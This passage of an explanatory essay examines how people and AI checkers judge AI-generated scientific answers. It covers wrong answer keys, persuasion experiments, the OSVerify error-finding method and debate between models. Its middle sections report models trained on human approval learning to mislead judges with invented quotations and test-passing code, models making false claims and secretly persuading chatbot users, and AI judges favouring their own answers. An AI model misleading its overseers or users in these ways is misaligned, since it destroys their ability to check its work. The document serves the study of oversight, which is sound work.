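They also tested some hypotheses in the laboratory. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He tested five on human liver cells, two he had picked and three from Co-Scientist. Neither of his own worked, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced scarring. This is experimental evidence that those two suggestions were more than plausible, though a drug that works on cells in a dish may still fail in patients. Five drugs are also too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

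### How long patients take to give an answer

In medicine, it can take years to find out whether a hypothesis is true. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used specialised AI software to pick out a protein called TNIK as a likely cause of scarring, then other AI software to design a molecule that blocks it. Neither was a reasoning model. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug.

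Testing the candidate has taken much longer. The drug first went through safety trials in healthy volunteers, then through a Phase IIa trial in 71 patients. The results of the Phase IIa trial, which compared three dosing schedules with a placebo, appeared in 2025. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could force out after a deep breath. Over 12 weeks, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in those on the placebo.

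That is a difference of about 119 ml in the drug's favour, but each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC gives the 95% confidence intervals as 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Half the width of each interval divided by 1.96 gives a standard error, about 45 ml for the drug and 49 ml for the placebo. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of the difference is

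$$\sqrt{45^2+49^2}\approx 66\text{ ml},$$

so the interval for the difference runs from roughly −11 to 248 ml. The result is encouraging, but the trial can't rule out that the drug does nothing for breathing. Its main purpose was to test safety.

Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in the Phase III trial a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company says the trial, in which 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, is designed to settle the question. No patient can finish before September 2027. Reasoning models can already propose drug targets in an afternoon, but for targets proposed today, the first clear evidence of whether they help patients would arrive long after developers had replaced the model.

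### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key lets researchers grade AI answers without waiting for new results, but the people who write the key can make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the models of early 2025. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reviewed 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions using one of those agents and independent specialists. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers to these questions and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

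One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. Metacelsus points out in a comment on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that the official answer is oganesson. Physicists first made oganesson that year, producing a few atoms at most, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. Calculations suggest that it would be a solid rather than a gas at room temperature. A model that answered "radon", the rarest noble gas found in nature, would be marked wrong.

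The way the organisers chose questions helps explain the errors. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models can answer 90% of the questions correctly. The filter removes 855 of the 950 questions with a correct key and leaves 95. It removes hardly any of the 50 with a wrong key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. A human reviewer could have caught them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check it fully.

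The exam's makers reviewed a health-focused set of questions and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 18%, or 25% by a method closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of the problem. FutureHouse's figure is also uncertain, because its agent can misread papers and the papers can be wrong. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

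Wrong keys distort the scores of strong models most. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, and a model that is truly right a share $t$ of the time never happens to match a wrong key, its score is

$$(1-e)\,t.$$

The table applies this to three imaginary models, with 29% of the keys wrong.

| True accuracy | Score | Share of the answers marked wrong that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 7% |
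| 60% | 43% | 30% |
| 95% | 67% | 85% |

When the weakest model's answer is marked wrong, it nearly always is wrong, but most of the strongest model's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. Studying them to learn where that model fails would be badly misleading. Because the key contains errors, a model that answered every question correctly would score 71%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen the official answers in training or shared the question writer's misconception.

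Google DeepMind says that leading models now outperform human experts on Humanity's Last Exam. The answer key is wrong for some of the questions that FutureHouse reviewed, but these errors affect only about 4% of the whole exam and would mostly have lowered the models' scores, so they don't undermine that claim. They matter more when comparing the best models, whose scores may differ by only a few points. *SciPredict* may have similar errors, since its answer key consists of published findings, some of which may not replicate.

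### Right predictions and wrong explanations

A correct prediction may be weak evidence for the explanation that came with it, even when the result is reliable. BrainBench only compares probabilities and involves no explanation. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models trained on scientific text written backwards that also did very well on BrainBench. The patterns those models had learned were enough to pick out the real finding without anything resembling a scientist's argument.

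How much a result supports an explanation depends on how likely the result would have been without it:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{result if the explanation is right})}{P(\text{result if it is wrong})}.$$

In one of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a second model to a program that guesses who wrote a text, and averaging the two models' predictions. The program's error, on a standard measure, fell from 0.432 to 0.361. Suppose someone had predicted this improvement, reasoning that the two models make different mistakes, which averaging cancels out. If that explanation guarantees an improvement, and half of such changes bring one anyway, the result only doubles the odds that the explanation is right. The second model might instead be better than the first. Running it alone would help distinguish the two explanations, because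 if it also reached 0.361, the averaging had added nothing.

Researchers gave the AI system Kosmos unpublished data on the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos correctly identified the main change, in how cells handle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched the researchers' own. It then concluded that the cells were recycling these building blocks, not making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues warn that the claim that they weren't making new ones isn't secure. The data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and a cell can have the same amount whether it makes a substance slowly or quickly. The accuracy of Kosmos's estimates is therefore no reason to believe its account of where the building blocks came from.

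Rentosertib's trial might also fail to show whether TNIK causes scarring. If patients improve, the drug works, but it might work by affecting something other than TNIK. If the trial fails, TNIK could still be a cause of scarring, since the dose might be too low or the side effects too severe. In the earlier trial, liver toxicity was among the most common reasons for stopping treatment. To test the explanation, researchers need an experiment whose outcome depends on whether it is true, such as giving the drug to scarring cells that lack TNIK. If the drug worked just as well in those cells, blocking TNIK could not be the reason.

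## Can people tell a correct answer from a convincing one?

Until an experiment settles a scientific question, people can only read a model's answer and decide whether to believe it. Researchers test how well people do this by showing them AI answers to questions whose correct answers the researchers know.

### Wrong answers after training on approval

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), measured how training a model on human approval changes people's ability to judge its answers. Such training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The experiment used small models that are very weak by today's standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs to solve puzzles.

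People then judged answers to 250 questions on each task, some produced before the models' training and some after it. For the passages, 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, and were paid twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per judgment and could run the program on their own tests.

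The passage model was trained twice, once with a reward from a model that predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and once with a reward from a model that predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle, which imitated the few simple tests that people tended to write.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts overall, before → after |
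|---|---|---|
| Passages, predicted verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, predicted preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate than before. In the first row, readers judged the trained model's answers correctly less than half the time. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they weren't being careless. The trained model invented more believable quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test people thought of. In one example, its program passed fewer of the official tests than the untrained model's program, but people caught only the untrained model's mistake.

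When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead of for winning approval, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs, rather than the reward for approval, may explain much of the result. During training, the software cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its length, which usually removed the part that contained the answer. The model that gave the rewards received none of the passage, so it couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

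Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the preference-based reward and switched to a newer model. Accuracy now rose with the reward. They did not repeat the other two set-ups or the trial with human judges. The programming result may hold up better, because the software had cut short only about 30% of the puzzles. The original researchers replied that people with little time can't check a long document either.

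The experiment is therefore poor evidence about training in general, but it is still informative about cases where the model can't find the truth and the grader can't recognise it. If they could, telling the truth would be a good way to win approval, but in these cases the grader can reward only how the argument sounds. The bugs created this situation by accident, and it also arises naturally with open questions.

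Later studies point the same way, though they did not repeat the test. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on approval raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to above 80%, while several kinds of misleading language became more common, including paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compared newer models with their reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the answers somewhat more accurate. From reading the answers, the researchers also thought reasoning made them look more confident and persuasive, whether the claim in question was true or false, but they did not test this on other people.

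### Short arguments and long explanations

Even a few sentences of argument can make it harder to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o argued against it by saying that the bedroom is a shared space in many households.

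People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows results averaged across the study's two sets of questions. The ratings for answers without an argument came from an earlier study with different raters.

| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
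| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Even arguing for a right answer made it look less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that seeing someone defend an obvious answer makes people wonder whether it needs defending. The raters knew as much about everyday life as anyone, yet they would have judged better without the arguments. On hard questions, readers have less knowledge to fall back on, but an argument may also give them facts they need, whereas the arguments in this study added no new evidence.

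Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some people saw a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words. Others saw a short one, or just a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

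People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. To measure whether this trust was well placed, the researchers calculated how often a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who saw the long explanations scored 54% and those who saw only the single sentence scored 57%, so the extra hundred words didn't help. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities were useful for identifying doubtful answers, but the models' ordinary explanations didn't convey that information. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence.

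These participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model on an exam question, their answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's original answer was right 39% of the time.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model which side to argue and measure how far people's opinions move. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Political opinions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, but many of the claims made to support them can be checked. The researchers used an AI system to check about 467,000 of the models' claims and had professional fact-checkers test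 that system on a sample.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate:

- Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.
- Picking the most persuasive of a dozen or more possible replies, as predicted by another model, moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points in openly available models and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.
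- A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The number of claims did matter. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15 true ones instead of 5, so a listener would have learned more from the persuasive model and also picked up more errors.

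Many of the same researchers then tested AI against elite debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a chat about something else, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p.

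The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

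*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive when the facts support its argument. Nearly 4,000 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people trusted it more when it had argued for the conspiracy. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

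### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Paid volunteers who sit through a debate may be easier to persuade than people going about their lives. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other users kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

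If the answers had been votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of hints would have moved the result by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero). The single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

The hints did so little partly because 40% of the users never saw one, even after the researchers changed the app to encourage talk about the economy. A passing remark is also a much weaker form of argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. On a finer scale of opinion, the hints had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If all of it came from the 60% who saw a hint, the effect on them was about 0.06, a sixth of the 0.36 for the open conversation.

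These results are reassuring about secret campaigns. Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that the persuasive power seen in studies has not shown up in the real world. But someone who asks a model a hard question and reads its reasoning is in a situation closer to the open conversation, because they have chosen to hear an argument on that subject. The main difference is that a model answering a question usually hasn't been told to change anyone's mind.

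Even strong effects tend to fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading limits the harm to public opinion, but it helps less when someone has to act on an answer the same day.

### What a reader's agreement is worth

None of this makes a persuasive answer more likely to be wrong. Correct proofs persuade people too, and most of the claims in these experiments were accurate. What persuasive power weakens is the reader's agreement as evidence of truth. Agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

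$$\frac{P(\text{reader accepts}\mid\text{answer is right})}{P(\text{reader accepts}\mid\text{answer is wrong})}.$$

Suppose a model is right half the time and readers accept 80% of its right answers. If they also accept 41% of its wrong answers, as the readers in the 2024 experiment did at first, 66% of the answers they accept are right. If they accept 65% of its wrong answers, as they did after training, the share falls to 55%.

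In the extreme case, a model argues so well that readers accept 95% of both its right and its wrong answers. Reading its arguments then doesn't help them judge which answers are right. If the model is right 99% of the time, readers will still end up with mostly true beliefs, but only because the model is accurate. They would do just as well reading only its answers. Somebody has to check a sample of the answers by other means to know that the model is right 99% of the time and not 60%.

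### Readers with time, knowledge and a duty to find faults

People judge answers better under better conditions. Most of these participants were not experts, had only minutes, and didn't have to defend their verdicts to anyone. The official answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so readers with enough time could agree on answers that hurried readers often got wrong.

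Knowing more about an issue seems to help only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But the more knowledgeable group were members of the public, not specialists. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability, so their experiment can't show how much better an expert would have done.

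The clearest evidence on experts comes from mathematics, where specialists found fundamental flaws in most of the Erdős answers they graded, all of which an AI checker had passed. To fool them, a false proof written to impress would have had to get past a reader who tested every step. But experts miss errors too, since the mistakes that Castillo-Ramirez confirmed in published papers had all got past their authors, and presumably past referees whose job was to look for them.

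Requiring readers to find faults may also lead them to reject good answers along with bad ones, if they collect objections without testing them. In the common-sense experiment, arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of right answers by about 1.2 points and those of wrong answers by about 0.5, though some of that difference arose because right answers started with higher ratings.

Experts judge an answer best when they can check it against something other than the model's argument, as the scientists who audited Kosmos did. A doctor who reads a model's case for an underactive thyroid can order a blood test, and the result will not depend on how well the model writes.

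## Can AI checkers find the errors that people miss?

A specialist may need days to check a proof that a model wrote in an hour, so researchers increasingly use models to check proofs too. A model can read the same page sixteen times without getting tired. But it may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, and polished writing may mislead it as it does human readers.

### One judge and many votes

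The simplest AI checker is a single model that reads a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is right. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Only about 65 of the answers were right. The counts below fit the published percentages.

| Checker | Answers accepted | Right answers among them | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
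| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 445 | 59 | 13% |
| OpenAI's o3, asked once | 246 | 51 | 21% |
| o3, majority of five verdicts | 143 | 37 | 26% |
| o3, five verdicts that all agree | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| Five different models, majority | 328 | 59 | 18% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three rounds of checks, all agree | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 89% of the wrong answers, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Even the strictest checker in the table accepted more wrong answers than right ones. A program that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any of these checkers. Some of the exam's official answers are wrong, so the checkers may have been slightly more accurate than their scores in the table.

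These models are old now, but newer ones also struggle to judge work on advanced subjects. In *DPrivBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an algorithm meets a stated standard of differential privacy, which limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise. The researchers could turn a true claim into a false one by halving the noise and changing nothing else. The strongest models did well on textbook cases like this, but no model, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was consistently good on algorithms from the research literature.

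AI judges also have biases unrelated to whether an answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists three known ones: a preference for answers in a certain position, for longer answers, and for the judge's own answers. In the paper's experiments, letting a model argue for its own answer made the judge more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Nie, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini favoured its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated answers from other OpenAI models, and Claude overrated answers from all the models. When the researchers used six checkers to rank the models by accuracy, the rankings varied so much that four different models came first at least once.

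Asking the judge several times and taking a vote removes some of the randomness. If 15 judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 79% of the time, and with 101 judges this rises to 98%. But votes from the same model are far from independent, because a model that tends to miss a certain sign error will miss it in most of its votes.

The table shows that extra votes can add little. Requiring all five of o3's verdicts to agree, instead of a majority, removed about three-quarters of both the wrong and the right answers that had passed, so the share that was right didn't change. Using five different models didn't help either, because the weaker judges outvoted o3. The best result came from asking different questions about each answer. In one check, a model guessed the question from the answer alone and compared its guess with the real question. In another,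 a model looked for factual and logical mistakes, and in a third, a model judged the answer as a whole.

### What passed on unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues then used a three-round checker of this kind on questions with no known answer. They started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept those that were at least two years old and had attracted plenty of interest, then used models and human reviewers to choose 500. Most are about mathematics and science, but some are about history or ask for the title of a half-remembered novel.

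The checker accepted at least one model's answer to 144 of the 500 questions. Experts, some of whom had asked the original questions, judged the answers to 91 of these and confirmed 10, or 11%. Most of the confirmed answers were in mathematics. A common failure was an invented reference, which the checker missed because it couldn't look anything up.

The true share was probably higher than 11%. It is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the reviewers reached a verdict on wrong answers more often. The share would be 44% if all 53 unreviewed questions had a correct answer and 7% if none did, so either way, most of the questions that seemed solved were not.

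GPT-5, a later model, has passed the checker more often than any model in the original group. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, the project's public leaderboard, lists 88 accepted answers from GPT-5 and 75 from o3-pro, the best of the original group. But it lists four confirmed answers from o3-pro and none from GPT-5, and the total number of solved questions is still ten. Perhaps few volunteers have looked at the newer answers. Until more do, the higher pass rate could mean that GPT-5 solves more of the questions or that its wrong answers are harder for the checker to catch.

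### Searching for errors, then testing them

Nie, Liu and colleagues wanted a strict checker, so that experts wouldn't waste time on wrong answers. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, focus more on keeping correct solutions. Correct solutions to open problems are rare, so a checker that rejects one may lose a discovery. They set a limit on the false rejection rate, usually 5%, and try to catch as many wrong solutions as they can within that limit. Experts then read the solutions that pass.

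The number of solutions an expert must read for each correct one is 1 divided by the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the false rejection rate is held at 5%, the checker can save experts' time only by accepting fewer wrong solutions.

OSVerify, a method from Nie, Ye and colleagues, is based on the idea that errors are easier to confirm than to find. One solution in their test data claimed that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, and no three of them share a corner, then every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is split into two, side by side. The vertical cut stops halfway up, where only two rectangles have a corner. This example takes some imagination to think of but only a few seconds to check. The experts who first labelled the solution had marked every step as correct. It was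 one of five such solutions, out of 42, that Nie, Ye and colleagues found to be wrong.

OSVerify works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and each part into two more, stopping early if a part is too simple to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole, two halves and four quarters.
2. For each piece, a model called the proposer lists possible errors and explains why each would ruin the solution. It always has the whole solution for context.
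3. A validator, which may be the same model with different instructions, considers one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times for each error.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set so that it rejects no more than 5% of correct solutions.

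The method uses the highest score rather than the average because one fatal error invalidates a proof. Suppose only three of 16 judges notice a subtle error when they read a whole proof. In an ordinary vote, a correct proof might also get three rejections from false alarms. But if the proposer finds the error even once, the validator can examine it directly, and perhaps 15 of the 16 verdicts will confirm it.

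Nie, Ye and colleagues tested this on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university contest; on Hard2Verify, a set of contest solutions; and on 94 solutions to First Proof's research problems. They used weak models as checkers to imitate a future in which problems are too hard for the checker to solve. The table gives the share of wrong solutions caught when the checker could reject at most 5% of the correct ones.

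| Model and method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, vote of 16 | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini, single judge | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, vote of 16 | 58% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

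A single judge can score zero even if it notices errors, because it gives only a yes or a no and so has no threshold to adjust. If it rejects more than 5% of correct solutions, the only way to stay within the limit is to accept everything. With a 10% limit, the single gpt-oss-120b judge caught 43% of the wrong First Proof solutions. A vote can be made more lenient by requiring more rejections, but extra votes soon stop helping. Going from 16 votes to 64 left the result on First Proof at about 36%.

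The researchers trained the validator with reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors. Other models with access to reference solutions had helped label which errors were substantial, and the validator earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. Training helped most on the Putnam problems, which resembled much of the training data. It didn't help on Hard2Verify. The validator can only confirm errors that have been proposed, and even before training it caught nearly every wrong solution there for which the proposer had found a real error.

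The effect on an expert's workload depends on how many answers are correct to begin with. The next table applies the First Proof results for gpt-oss-120b to 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct, on the assumption that every method except the single judge rejects exactly 5% of the correct ones.

| Method | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are true | Answers read per correct one |
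|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 200 | 800 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Vote of 16 | 190 | 513 | 27% | 3.7 |
| OSVerify | 190 | 336 | 36% | 2.8 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 190 | 302 | 39% | 2.6 |

The best version saves an expert about half the work of reading all 1,000 answers, but wrongly rejects ten correct ones. It is far less useful to someone who can't check the answers, because 61% of those it accepts are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were correct, 95% of the accepted ones would be wrong.

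The results somewhat overstate how well the checkers work, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same solutions on which they measured success. With only 35 correct First Proof solutions, a 5% limit lets the checker reject one but not two, so a single solution can change the threshold. For the Putnam problems, the researchers also set the threshold on 100 separate correct solutions, as a real user would have to. OSVerify then caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected two of the 50 correct ones. Voting caught none, because no threshold rejected few enough correct solutions. The researchers report no such test for First Proof. A stronger model might do better on all these problems, but developers would also want to use it on harder ones.

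### Real errors in eleven preprints

Nie, Ye and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision. OpenAI's own models had overlooked these mistakes. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify found them using GPT-6 Astra, also an OpenAI model. A checker that uses a company's own model can therefore find errors that the company's checks missed, if it searches in a different way or for longer.

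Finding a mistake in a paper doesn't show that its result is false. A journal editor who rejected every paper with a mistake would have thrown out 11 sound conclusions. The review also gives no false rejection rate, because every paper in it contained a mistake. Nie, Ye and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the experts had to read or how many errors OSVerify missed.

Two other cases bear more directly on whether AI can catch fatal errors that other reviewers miss. The *Notes* describe an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that two ways of building a basis (a set of building blocks for a mathematical space) give the same result. OSVerify found a major error in the first draft. GPT-6 Pro repaired that error, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. In the second case, human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI checks had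 missed an error in a draft about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. OSVerify found it using GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that had missed it.

These cases are good examples of what a careful search can find, but Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes*, chose them and helped to develop OSVerify. A fairer comparison would give each checker the same papers and amount of computing, include some papers known to be correct, and count the false alarms.

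Missed errors do more damage when the checker is part of the system that writes the proof. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several models work on a problem at once and a verifier decides what to add to their shared notes. If the verifier accepts a false lemma, the models may then build on it and repeat it in increasingly confident terms.

Bolzano made about 3,800 attempts at open problems taken from research papers and flagged 485 results as promising. Zámečník and colleagues estimate, partly from AI assessments, that it solved about 214. They report only four solutions from one collection of 420 problems. They checked these four carefully, and the original papers' authors confirmed them, though those authors reviewed only the main idea of two. As in the Erdős study, the failures included rediscoveries of known results and proofs of statements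 weaker than the original question.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong model defend different answers, and a weaker model or a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

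Suppose a model defends a false theorem with an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which quarter, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single step. The judge only has to check that step. This works if the opponent can find the mistake and the judge can recognise it.

The idea's first real successes came from reading tests. Bowman describes a study in which human debaters had read a long story and could show short quotations from it to judges who had not. After months of training and careful work, the judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time, roughly ten percentage points more than when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

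In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters and AI judges. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that judges who hadn't read the story were right 76% of the time after a debate between models trained to be persuasive, and 54% without a debate. Guessing would have given 50%. Longer arguments also swayed the judges, even when those arguments were less persuasive.

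Much of this benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave the judges evidence they otherwise lacked. Debate has done less well when the judge can already see everything relevant, as with a proof. A Google DeepMind study from the same year found that in such cases it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The single adviser is also a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the adviser in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model consulted in real life usually gives the answer it would choose itself.

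Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. In their version, one model proposes an answer of its own and defends it, and a critic may agree or disagree. They tested five pairs of models, each with a weaker judge, on programming problems and on visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. In three pairs, the critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

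The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested its objections. For example, if a critic gives an input on which a program should fail, the judge can work through the program with that input. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judges checked much less once a critic joined in, and treated its objection as one more opinion. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. A single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The successful part of the debate was therefore much like OSVerify, in which one model raises a specific objection and another tests it.

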